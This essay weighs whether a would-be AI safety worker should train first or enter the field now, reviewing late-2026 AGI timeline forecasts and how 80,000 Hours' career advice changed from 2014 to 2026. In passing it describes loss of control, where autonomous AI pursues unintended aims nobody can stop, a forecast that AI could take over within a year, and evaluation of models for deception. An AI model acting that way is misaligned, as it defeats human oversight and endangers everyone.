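# Build skills first or enter AI safety work now? Career choice when transformative AI may come soon

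## The choice and the forecasts behind it

A student in the second year of a master's degree in computer science wants to help reduce the risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and has two offers. One is a doctorate in machine learning that would start in autumn 2027 and end in about 2032. The other is a three-month research fellowship in AI safety in the summer of 2027, after which the student would look for a job in the field. The doctorate would probably make the student better at safety work but delay the start of that work by about five years. Whether the added skill would justify the delay depends a good deal on when AI becomes powerful enough to change the world, and forecasters' dates for that differ by decades.

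People well outside computer science face the same choice. AI safety work aims to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and includes policy, operations and communications as well as research. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, said on its podcast in May 2026 that many organisations in the field say their main shortage is in operations, which includes management, accounting, hiring and finding offices. A manager could move into such a job now or spend two more years in a large company first. A civil servant could apply for a policy post or take another degree.

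What people gain by waiting goes by the name of career capital. In 80,000 Hours' *Career capital* the term covers anything that puts a person in a better position to make a difference later, and it has five components:

- skills and knowledge
- connections, meaning the people through whom one finds jobs and collaborators
- credentials, meaning any proof of skill that an employer will accept, from a law degree to a body of published code
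- character, such as the integrity and judgement that lead others to trust a person with a serious decision
- runway, the length of time a person could live comfortably without an income

Career capital can be transferable (useful in many fields), as with a consulting job or a general degree, or targeted to one field or role. Both of the student's options build career capital, but at different speeds and in different mixes of the two kinds.

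Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of the near future, predicted that superhuman AI would have an even larger effect within a decade. Many forecasters instead use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most human cognitive work, though each defines it differently. Forecasts of when either will arrive are called timelines, and "short" timelines put the arrival within about five years.

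### How early AI cuts the return on training

The value of training depends on how long a person can use it afterwards. In an example from 80,000 Hours, someone who learns public speaking at 22 can give talks for decades, while someone who learns it a year before retirement gets little use from it. A person's working horizon is the number of years in which their work can still affect the outcome. In most careers it ends at retirement. In AI safety, transformative AI may end it much earlier, and could do so in three ways.

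The worst possibility is a catastrophe that ends the student's career and much else. People in the field worry most about loss of control, in which autonomous AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and nobody can stop them. The student's skills would then be useless, and the student would have spent years acquiring them when they might have been helping to prevent the disaster.

AI could also take over the work without harming anyone. If AI systems can run the experiments or draft the policy papers better and more cheaply than a newly trained person, the training loses its point. This would not happen to every job at once. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compared a newly built superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who still lacks practical experience, relationships and trust. He estimated that such a system would need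 six months to 20 years before it could fill senior posts, depending on the job.

The decisive choices might instead come before the person is ready. 80,000 Hours expects the most consequential moments to be when truly advanced systems are deployed, perhaps irreversibly, and when key treaties are signed. A student halfway through a thesis at that point may go on to have a long and useful career but miss the period when their work could have changed the most. 80,000 Hours concludes that people should aim to be in the best possible position before those moments arrive, which counts against being unprepared as well as being late.

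AI might automate most technical research in 2028 while governments keep negotiating until 2035, or a government might settle the main rules before AI can replace any researcher. Two people who believe the same forecast can therefore have different amounts of time left to do useful work if one is a researcher and the other a diplomat. So it matters a great deal exactly what a forecaster is predicting.

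### The forecasts of late 2026

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, and from the heads of Google DeepMind. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave the group's new forecasts on November 10 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In September, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg told the Financial Times that he stood by his earlier estimate for "minimal AGI". 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) relays his remarks in Chinese, and The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* explains what he means by the term. Kanchwala (2026) reported the view of DeepMind's chief executive in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Ord's dates are later. The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*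 (2026), which reports the answers of a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events).

| Forecaster | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
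| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Shane Legg (The Decoder) | Minimal AGI: can do the cognitive tasks that most people can do | 50% chance by 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis (Kanchwala) | AGI: human-level cognition across the full range of abilities | Two to three years from October 2026 |
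| Toby Ord (Wiblin) | Transformative AI: capable of taking over the world and of at least doubling the pace of science | Median 2038; 80% interval from about three years to over 100 |
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | AGI: beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it comes before 2100 |

The AI Futures Project revised its timelines very recently. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines were only slightly shorter than before. Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues read this as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to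 AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. When they extended various recent trends, the Superhuman AI Researcher arrived between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Their main model, limited to runs that matched METR's figure, gave a median of February 2027.

Much here depends on one rough number. METR would not have been surprised by a true value anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The group published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though it thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. It also could not say with confidence why its earlier model had failed.

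Individual forecasters also revise their estimates substantially. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the AI Futures Project, had a median date for AGI of around 2070 in 2018, about 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, according to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. A person who plans a five-year doctorate around today's forecasts can expect them to change well before graduation.

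### How much of the disagreement is about words

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Legg disagreed with both and, according to 凤凰网科技, doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work. Taken at face value, the dates given for the arrival of "AGI" run from September 2026 to 2050.

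Legg's term, minimal AGI, requires only the skill of a typical person, but the test for it is strict. A system must pass on all the usual human cognitive tasks, and then teams with full access to it must search for months without finding a weak point. The Decoder reports that Legg expects "full AGI", which could also produce new scientific theories or compose symphonies, three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI came in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean something close to full AGI, yet he expects it by about 2029. His proposed test is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. The two DeepMind leaders are probably a few years apart on when the same event will happen, even though their forecasts sound similar.

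The panel's date needs the most care. Its AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every such occupation. It must also be on sale, and cost no more than five times what the equivalent human labour costs. The date that panelists forecast is the year in which most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. And the median of 2050 is conditional. Experts gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 at all and, if it does, a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these together gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so that the unconditional median falls in the late 2050s. (This is only approximate, since it combines the medians of separate answers.)

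These experts see a substantial chance of major change before 2050, their median date for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked them how AI would rank by 2040 among the technologies of history. On average, they gave a 35% chance that it would be on a level with electricity, 24% with agriculture, and 11% with the rise of humans. They therefore see about a one-in-three chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040. If the standard is change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, their timelines are a good deal shorter than the 2050 median suggests.

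Different definitions do not fully explain the gap between the forecasts. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is if anything more skilled than the panel's AGI, since it has to beat the best experts and not just the 90th percentile, yet the AI Futures Project gives it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. The panel's extra conditions on price and availability might explain a few years of the gap, but hardly decades. Timing explains some of the rest, because the survey closed on May 11, months before the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast. The remaining disagreement is mostly over whether AI that does AI research will speed up its own improvement. Ord thinks it probably will not set off an explosive acceleration, but does not rule one out.

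### What the spread is good for

One way to choose among forecasters is to look at who has been right lately. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AGI Society notes that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed an internal AI model's proposed solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd judged his own forecasts to be mostly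 too slow as well.

This is a reason to discount the latest dates somewhat, though 18 months is a short trial and most of the misses concerned benchmarks, mathematics and company revenue. The cautious forecasters did well on the wider economy, where most had expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public, suggests that the gap between AI's abilities and its economic effects could persist. Even in a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts surveyed forecast annual growth of around 4%, and a fall in the share of American adults in the labour force from 62% to 55% by 2050. Those changes are big, but much smaller and slower than an Industrial Revolution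 in five years. The date when AI gains a capability is therefore at best an early bound on the date when society is transformed.

These forecasts do not point to a single year. Even the AI Futures Project gives at least a 35% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will not arrive before 2028, and Ord's interval covers more than a century. Todd of 80,000 Hours finds it more useful to plan around three scenarios. In the short one, AGI arrives by about 2030. In the medium one, bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay automated AI research until the early 2030s. In the long one, current methods reach their limits and progress plateaus for decades.

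A doctorate that ends in 2032 would finish after AGI arrives in the short scenario, at around the same time in the medium one, and with most of a career still ahead in the long one. A summer fellowship would end before almost all of the dates in the table, although not necessarily before a Superhuman AI Researcher. The student has to decide how likely each scenario is, which amounts to choosing a hazard rate (the chance per year that transformative AI arrives, given that it has not arrived yet). They also have to ask which milestone would make the job they want unavailable. That could be the first one in the table for someone who wants to be a laboratory researcher, but for someone who hopes to help negotiate a treaty, it may be an event that none of these forecasters put a date on.

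## How career advisers changed their guidance, 2014 to 2026

In 2014, 80,000 Hours would probably have advised the student with two offers to take the doctorate, because it told most people to build career capital first. From the end of 2017 it would have told the student to aim directly at AI safety, though in practice that often meant a doctorate as well. In its 2026 guide, it leaves the decision to the student but calls for a much stronger reason to delay if transformative AI is close.

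80,000 Hours has the longest public record of any adviser in the field, and for years it published lists of its own mistakes, so readers can usually see why it changed its advice. For most of the period, the reasons it gave were which problems it wanted people to work on, which skills were scarce in that work, and how readers had misread its earlier advice. Shorter AI timelines became a prominent stated reason only in 2025.

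### Build career capital first, 2013 to 2017

In an early post on the 80,000 Hours blog, Matt Wage argued that people should hurry because resources for improving the world are worth far more if you have them sooner. He called this the haste consideration. His example was recruiting people to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible. Each recruit could do good and perhaps persuade others to join, so the benefits of starting early would compound. The argument did not depend on when powerful AI would arrive, or on any other deadline.

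By contrast, the organisation's general advice in July 2013 favoured looking first for the jobs that do most to build a career, especially for people just starting out, and only then considering immediate impact (Todd, 2013). Two articles from October 2014 developed this position. *Which jobs put you in the best long-term position?* (Todd, 2014) warned that many people take early jobs that leave them stranded later. *Should you wait to make a difference?* (80,000 Hours, 2014) dealt directly with timing. It was published on 26 October 2014 and revised in April 2017, and only the revised text remains on the site.

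It advises people to build career capital early in their careers, because most can still improve a great deal and gains made early last longest. After that, they should turn to short-run impact if the problem they want to work on is urgent, and otherwise keep investing in themselves. People who are very unsure which problem matters most should learn transferable skills such as marketing and management. It also recommends that everyone do some good throughout, for example by giving away 10% of their income, so that they do not burn out or lose the habit.

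In its 2014 advice, 80,000 Hours used "urgent" to describe a new, fast-growing area in which other people would soon take the best opportunities. It weighed this urgency against the benefits of waiting, since research keeps improving our knowledge of what works and a person's view of which cause is best may change. The text does not mention AI. When a field fills up, each year of delay makes a newcomer's work somewhat less valuable, but rarely worthless. If transformative AI arrives before the newcomer is ready, however, much of the work may be worth nothing. The 2014 advice did not account for that possibility, so an early-career student could follow it into a long degree without considering when transformative AI might arrive.

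Management consulting became the standard example of a good early job. Beckstead (2015), in *Management consulting (for skill-building & earning to give)*, recommended it as a way for people to keep their options open while earning well. The recommendation was limited to people with strong academic credentials who either were unsure of their long-term plans and had no high-impact alternative at hand, or wanted to earn to give (take a well-paid job in order to donate) but did not suit quantitative trading or technology entrepreneurship. In the 2017 edition of its career guide, 80,000 Hours (2017) listed "not building flexible career capital" as a mistake, using "flexible" for transferable capital and "narrow" for targeted capital.

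### The turn to targeted career capital

By the end of 2017, 80,000 Hours thought readers had taken its earlier advice too far. Its *Annual review December 2017* (2017) reported that engaged readers were going into consulting, software engineering and technology start-ups. Staff thought these were rarely the best early choices for people focused on the problems the organisation ranked highest. They thought most such people should instead enter a "priority path" directly, or perhaps go to graduate school. Priority paths were the careers 80,000 Hours most wanted to fill, including AI safety research and AI policy.

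The review gave three reasons. First, targeted career capital is usually more useful to someone who already knows which problem they want to work on, so consulting is the better choice only for people who are very uncertain. Second, jobs with high immediate impact often build good career capital too, so the trade-off is smaller than it looks. Third, organisations in some priority paths valued the same person's help much less if it came a year later, and this discount rate on talent seemed to have risen.

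The argument from discount rates comes closest to an argument about time, but staff did not explain why the rates had risen or mention AI timelines. A year later, 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* recorded that staff should have been more sceptical of their 2018 survey of talent needs, particularly its figures on discount rates and the value of recent hires. They had given too little thought to how much senior staff time hiring and managing a recruit can take. They did not think this changed their core advice, but it weakens the case for hurry in that period and leaves the match between skills and problems as the main support for the change.

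80,000 Hours made technical AI safety its largest focus in 2017 because staff considered it the most urgent area they could contribute to. But the typical person it helped to enter the field was in their early to mid twenties, had studied a quantitative subject, and then went to graduate school. Because of 80,000 Hours, more than 15 people in graduate programmes were aiming for technical safety research by 2017.

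The organisation counted a "plan change" when someone switched career plans because of its advice and expected to do more good as a result. Among its larger plan changes in 2016, by its own rough estimate, 72% of people were already having an impact. In 2017 the share was 40%. Another 30% that year had passed a milestone but were still building career capital, and 30% had changed their plans without yet passing one. Staff attributed the drop to more people doing graduate study to enter research. The move to targeted career capital therefore changed what people trained for and probably lengthened their training, and at least at first it did not make them start sooner.

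### The old advice stays online

80,000 Hours blamed its own emphasis for the confusion. Its main guide had stressed flexibility too much, a ranking on its site had put consulting and technology entrepreneurship at the top, and its career quiz still scored them highly. Staff planned to publish a clarification in January 2018 and rewrite the guide's article on career capital later that year.

In 2018 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion board, pointed out that the 80,000 Hours website now gave opposite advice in two places. Newcomers who started from the front page would reach the career guide, which said that people tend to have most impact in their forties and should build broad, flexible skills in the meantime. The advice to build narrow career capital was deep in an annual review that few newcomers would open. The critic also objected to the review's heading,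 "People misunderstand our views on career capital", arguing that if the organisation had changed its mind, it should correct the page rather than fault readers for believing it.

Staff agreed that this was a mistake, apologised and put a note at the top of the old article. In the appendix to its review of 2018, 80,000 Hours wrote that the forum post had "rightly criticised" the old article, and that the note should have gone up a year earlier. Staff said they had been short of writing time. They had drafted two major articles on career capital but published neither. 80,000 Hours said the equivalent of two full-time staff, one of them mostly occupied with the podcast, looked after hundreds of pages of old content.

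80,000 Hours counted about 196,000 views of the outdated career quiz in 2018 alone, some of them before staff added a disclaimer and removed most links to it. The old message was also still online after the dispute ended. A copy of the guide that 80,000 Hours (2023) put online in February 2023 still had the heading about flexible career capital, more than five years after the annual review had moved away from that message.

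### Against consulting as a default

80,000 Hours explained the change more fully in a 2019 article on alternatives to consulting. It argued that the best long-term jobs usually need specialised knowledge of a pressing problem, which consulting does not provide. Staff guessed that anyone who could get an offer from a top consulting firm had at least a 65% chance of finding something better by searching more widely. They suggested research posts at think tanks, jobs at AI laboratories, promising start-ups, and graduate study in economics or machine learning. They had even met people with relevant doctorates from top programmes who thought they needed some time in consulting as well.

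80,000 Hours also explained how its views had changed since 2015. Its priority paths had shifted towards policy and research, for which corporate jobs are not the best preparation. It had become less keen on earning to give. It was also more confident about which problems mattered most, which made keeping every option open less valuable. Staff had also watched people's careers for seven years, and most of those who took prestigious corporate jobs and later returned to these problems did not seem to have overtaken those who had worked on them throughout.

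That last observation bears directly on whether to build skills first, but it is weak evidence because it rests on staff impressions of people they happened to know, and the two groups may have differed from the start. Staff themselves said the corporate group was not clearly worse off. Habiba Islam was one of the success stories in the 80,000 Hours review of 2018. She had trained as a barrister and worked as a consultant at PwC before taking a senior administrative job at two Oxford research institutes, one of which worked on AI risk. There she cleared up delays in hiring, finances and an office move. Nobody can say whether five years of professional work made her better at this than an earlier start would have.

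In the 2019 article, staff wrote that several years earlier they had put more weight on urgency, which had made them less keen on consulting, and that they had since become less sure how urgent it was to act. If anything, then, they were giving urgency less weight when they publicly turned against consulting, so shorter timelines cannot have been their stated reason.

80,000 Hours still hosts its old review, *Management consulting (for skill-building & earning to give)*, but staff have added a note warning that it makes consulting sound better than it is for many people.

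### Back towards skills in 2023

In 2019, 80,000 Hours replaced its career guide as its main text with a series on "key ideas", written for talented graduates who already wanted a large social impact (80,000 Hours, 2023). It brought the guide back in September 2023. The short answer in the chapter on career capital, *Which jobs put you in the best long-term position?*, was again to take options that build such capital, especially early in a career.

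This advice partly returned to the 2014 approach. It followed the early guide's order (build first, then contribute) but drew much of its content from the 2017 correction. The recommended examples now included information security and expertise on China, both useful for particular problems on the organisation's list, as well as jobs at fast-growing organisations and graduate study in economics. Staff told readers to be careful with humanities doctorates, charity jobs and vocational qualifications.

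80,000 Hours gave a reason for turning back towards skills when it introduced a series on skill-building. It said many readers had come away from the site undervaluing career capital and were choosing jobs for their immediate impact. Staff argued that a few jobs do far more good than most and that career capital is one of the main ways to reach them, so a person who neglects it gives up a lot of later impact for a small early gain. They added that the trade-off is often milder than people think, since working on an important problem can itself be good training. The first profiles in the series, on research, policy and technical skills among others, are dated September 2023 in the 80,000 Hours archive.

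In the same year Alex Lawsen of 80,000 Hours warned people against feeling that they must work on AI immediately. So the organisation was telling readers to slow down a little while some forecasters, including Kokotajlo, already had very short timelines.

Many of the changes up to this point seem to have been corrections for how readers responded to 80,000 Hours' earlier advice. Readers went into consulting after it promoted career capital, and when it then told them to aim at the problems directly, some neglected their skills. The organisation knew about this difficulty. In early 2020, staff compared their own views with those of engaged members of the effective altruism community. These members thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers, relative to other work on the long-term future, two to five times as highly as staff actually did. 80,000 Hours decided against a blunt post saying that most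 of the community should not work on AI, because a similar post about earning to give had once left a much stronger impression than staff intended. It published broader lists of problems and careers instead.

Advisers usually aimed each new piece of advice at people who had taken the previous one too far. Someone who has always put impact first and someone who has spent six years collecting degrees may need opposite corrections, and advisers writing a general guide have to choose which of them to address.

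### Timelines enter the advice

In April 2025, 80,000 Hours cited AI timelines as a reason for a major change for the first time. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that staff would put their proactive effort into helping the transition to AGI go well. They thought AGI could plausibly arrive much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier, and that there was limited time to influence it before laws and norms were fixed. They also suggested that other people consider whether their plans should produce results sooner. An 80,000 Hours article from the same month described the next five years as critical.

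80,000 Hours modestly lengthened the forecast behind this strategy in early 2026. Until January 2026 its announcement referred to AGI "by 2030". It now refers to AGI within the next decade. According to a footnote, staff think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, but they give neither period more than a 50% chance. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its own forecast. 80,000 Hours did not change its strategy when it changed the wording, and did not need to, because a field that must be ready by 2033 still needs people soon. But moving the most likely date from before 2030 to after it could change the decision for someone considering a five-year doctorate.

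The 2025 change was mainly about which problem people should work on. The 2026 edition of the guide also applies AI timelines to its advice on building career capital. 80,000 Hours now names three common mistakes: failing to invest in yourself, not finding out what would advance you most efficiently, and waiting too long to have an impact. It illustrates the first mistake with Kate, who went straight from university to a nonprofit, soon found she could advance no further, and had to move to the corporate sector for several years. She thinks she would have got further by starting there.

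To illustrate the opposite error, the 80,000 Hours guide compares two years at a nonprofit with two years at the professional services firm Deloitte followed by a move to a nonprofit. Starting at Deloitte makes sense only if it leads to a significantly more senior nonprofit job. Otherwise, the person has lost two years of useful work for nothing. If AI is going to change everything within five years and create opportunities that will never recur, the case for delay must be much stronger, although by the guide's rough arithmetic a year of training can still produce a net gain within five years.

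Timelines explain only part of the 2026 advice. 80,000 Hours warns against unnecessary degrees, which it describes as often "an expensive form of procrastination", on the grounds that more direct routes exist. That would be just as true if AGI were 50 years away. It also still uses the 2014 argument about fields filling up, now for global health and climate change, where staff think good opportunities are disappearing slowly enough that a decade of preparation could still be justified. According to a note to the chapter, urgency also varies by occupation. Communicators and movement builders have more reason to start early because their returns compound, which was Wage's point about recruitment. For alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), the total amount done before AGI matters most.

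80,000 Hours has softened its view of consulting again. *Which jobs best advance your career?*, also part of the current guide, is not fully negative, because its author has worked with many people who learned a lot in such jobs and later moved to something more meaningful. The guide adds that faster routes often exist, and that junior jobs that consist of making slides seem among the easiest to automate, a concern nobody raised in 2015.

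### Where other advisers come in

80,000 Hours has never claimed to advise everybody. In April 2020, it said what it would and would not provide so that other groups could fill the gaps, and described its own aim as filling key skill shortages in the most pressing problems. The 2025 change widened those gaps, because 80,000 Hours expected to do little or no research on careers unconnected with AI. It pointed to Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers as organisations already working on such careers.

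This affects how to read its advice on timing, because an adviser that has bet its strategy on AGI arriving fairly soon will mostly write for people inclined to make the same bet. Staff said openly that the bet might not work out, and that not everyone who wants to do good should work on AI. Someone still deciding between AI safety and, say, global health would do well to speak to an adviser that covers both.

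### Do the reversals make targeted training a bad bet?

The forum critic of 2018 later asked why anyone should spend years building narrow skills for the shortages the leading adviser now predicted, if its views had changed so much over five to ten years. A few years earlier it had strongly recommended consulting and technology start-ups. People who had made sacrifices to follow that advice now found that the adviser thought little of what they had done.

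Staff replied that the changes concerned which option was the very best, and that people who followed the older advice would usually still end up close to it. Someone who prepared for a government job in AI policy and found the area crowded could move to a think tank or to another part of technology policy. Crowding would also be good news, since it would mean that enough people were working on the problem. Staff also said that the organisation's views would keep changing, though more slowly, and that readers should therefore change course gradually and cautiously.

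The critic argued that not everyone would have such a soft landing. A person might spend years preparing for operations work at effective altruist organisations, then find far more applicants than posts. They would be left with ordinary operations jobs, perhaps worse than the career they gave up, and have less money to donate. It might be good for the world that other capable people filled the posts, but that would not help someone who had relied on the advice.

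Events since then have mostly favoured the staff on this point. 80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the top problem since 2016, so most of its reversals concerned how to prepare for a career rather than which problem to work on. The critic's example of operations has also held up poorly. Todd said in 2026 that many organisations feel their main shortage is in that area, although a shortage of experienced managers does not guarantee a job for a beginner. The people with most reason to complain about the 2017 change were those who had followed the earlier advice into consulting, where they built the transferable capital that was supposed to be safe.

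In one clear case, 80,000 Hours' targeted advice went wrong. In 2017 it encouraged people to pursue doctorates in machine learning as a way into safety research. In early 2018, some leading figures in the field told staff that only people able to enter one of the world's top three or so doctoral programmes should try. 80,000 Hours settled on the top ten, but admitted that it remained unsure. Some of the people it had advised the year before were already following the old recommendation, and staff were not confident enough in the new one to tell them to switch. Because machine learning is useful elsewhere, these students could still go into AI policy, engineering or a well-paid job from which to donate.

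The objection is stronger against long training than against targeted training in general. A student who spends six weeks or six months learning a skill that employers already want only has to predict demand over that period, but one whose doctorate ends in 2032 has to guess which skills AI safety will lack then. Between 2014 and 2026, people who guessed wrong generally had time to retrain, but in the short scenario they would not.

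## The case for entering AI safety work now

Some people in the field would tell the student to take the fellowship, and would probably add that even the summer of 2027 is late. Nikola Jurkovic, who has run workshops on planning for short timelines, gave a blunt version of this advice under the heading "Speedrun everything" in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2024). He suggested that anyone who plans to do X in order to do Y later should consider trying Y now. For example, someone who plans to spend a year at an irrelevant machine-learning company to earn the credentials for a job at an AGI company should consider applying to the AGI company directly.

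Benjamin Todd made a fuller case in 80,000 Hours' *The case for prioritising AI risks* (April 2025). He wrote that if people can find a role that suits them and reduces the risks, especially over the next five to ten years, taking it is probably the best thing they can do. He made exceptions for people who cannot change careers now and those who would be far better at working on another problem.

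Todd, Jurkovic and others give six main reasons for starting now. Each depends on a different assumption, so a person can accept some and reject the rest.

### The next few years may matter most

Todd thinks the yearly chance that someone builds powerful AI is unusually high until around 2030 and declines afterwards. AI companies have made progress largely by using more computing power. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a scientist at Anthropic, said in a June 2026 talk that the computation used to train the largest models had grown about ten-million-fold in a decade, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026). That growth cannot last, and if it slows before anyone has built transformative AI, the yearly chance should fall. A year of safety work in 2027 would then be more likely than a year in 2040 to come at the decisive time.

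This argument assumes that the peak will come in the next few years, but forecasts of its date keep moving. When Jurkovic wrote *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, his median date for AGI, which he defined as AI able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022, was the end of 2027. In February 2026 he added a note moving it to the end of 2029, because his predictions for 2025 had been a bit too bullish. In November, after METR estimated faster progress at Anthropic, he moved it back to around the end of 2027. Other forecasters reacted in the same way. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. The assumption looks safer than it did when Todd wrote, but a student planning around Jurkovic's median would have gained two years in February and lost them in November.

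Timelines can also be too short for this argument to help a newcomer. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 13 November 2026) argues that avoiding catastrophe may well require AI companies to pause or sharply slow development within six to 12 months. Jurkovic thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are doing work that is unlikely to help by then. He thinks they should probably switch to pressing the companies directly or lobbying California's government, or to lobbying the federal government if a major AI incident occurs. For technical people outside the companies, he favours measuring how fast AI is progressing and investigating incidents, though he wants some researchers to stay on alignment in case superintelligence arrives soon anyway.

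The period Jurkovic describes ends between May and November 2027. The student's fellowship would finish around September, too late to lead to a job in most of that period. If he is right, the student should look for something to do this winter. The argument favours the fellowship most clearly if transformative AI arrives between about 2028 and 2032, when the student could already be working after the fellowship but would not yet have finished a doctorate. The argument assumes that a year of work achieves at least as much if transformative AI comes soon as if it comes later, which people in the field dispute.

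### Returning to the old path if AI comes late

Todd also argues that entering now is fairly safe. If transformative AI arrives within five years, those who entered will have taken part in one of the most important transitions in history. If it does not, "you'll have time to return to your previous path", having learned about a technology that will matter anyway. Someone who waits and misjudges the timing cannot go back and do the work they missed.

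Some people have entered the field while keeping such a way back. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at the large AI safety funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), collects accounts of how people started. Adam Kaufman took time off from university to work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and is still there. Marius Hobbhahn paused a doctorate in machine learning, joined the research fellowship MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception. The grantmaker admits partly cherry-picking these stories. Since neither man has gone back, the stories also do not show how easy returning would have been.

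The risk of entering AI safety work now depends on how easily a person can return to what they gave up. A student on formal leave can usually resume a degree, but one who turns down a funded doctoral place may not get the offer again, and a civil servant who resigns may lose seniority.

### A small field

In April 2025, Todd estimated that fewer than 10,000 people were working full-time on reducing the risks from AI, compared with millions on established problems such as cancer and climate change. In a small field, many good projects have nobody working on them, so a newcomer can take on one that would otherwise go undone. If every doubling of the field produces about the same amount of progress, a person who joins 5,000 others adds about twice as much as one who joins 10,000. People who spend five years training will enter a much larger field if it is growing quickly.

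A commenter on Jurkovic's first post asked how anyone could still affect the outcome if AGI was three years away. Someone, apparently Jurkovic, replied that such a short timeline might make the problem harder to solve, but would also mean that less work gets done in total, so each additional person would increase the total by a larger proportion.

All this assumes that a person who joins adds to the number of people working, which is doubtful for research jobs. A researcher who moved into running AI safety programmes wrote in October 2025 that the best-known fellowships each drew thousands of applicants per round for fewer than 30 places. If the student declined the summer fellowship, someone nearly as good would probably take it. The student's contribution would then be the difference between the two people's work in the fellowship, plus whatever the other person would have done instead.

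Other parts of the field are understaffed. In a review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens looked at 34 areas of AI safety and identified 77 organisations. One of his main findings was that communication was neglected, as was advocacy aimed at getting policies implemented. The field's small size is therefore a better reason for a good lobbyist or writer to hurry than for one more applicant to a research fellowship.

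### Work that builds on itself

Matt Wage's early argument for haste was that recruits go on to recruit others. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker makes a similar case for capacity-building, the funder's term for work that includes running university groups, courses and fellowships. By spending a little time persuading an equally talented friend to work on the problem for life, a person can almost double their lifetime contribution. The grantmaker thinks many recent hires at large AI safety organisations would do more good by starting or joining a capacity-building group.

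The evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents had to name the four most important influences on their careers, without a list to choose from. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the funder's capacity-building team supported. They named university groups most often (25%), then 80,000 Hours (20%). The funder ran the survey itself, found some respondents through the organisations it was assessing, and may have primed them to think of its grantees. Because the survey covered only people who worked on these risks or seemed likely to, it also cannot show how many others attended a programme and then went into something else. Even so, the figures make it very likely that such programmes influence some careers.

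Recruitment is useful only if the recruits have time to work. Suppose a university group recruits a first-year undergraduate in autumn 2027 who graduates in 2030. That person might have a 40-year career in the long scenario but would contribute almost nothing in the short one. The argument that people should start early because their work compounds is therefore weakest on the short timelines that make the next few years look decisive, and people who share Jurkovic's view of 2027 can hardly rely on it.

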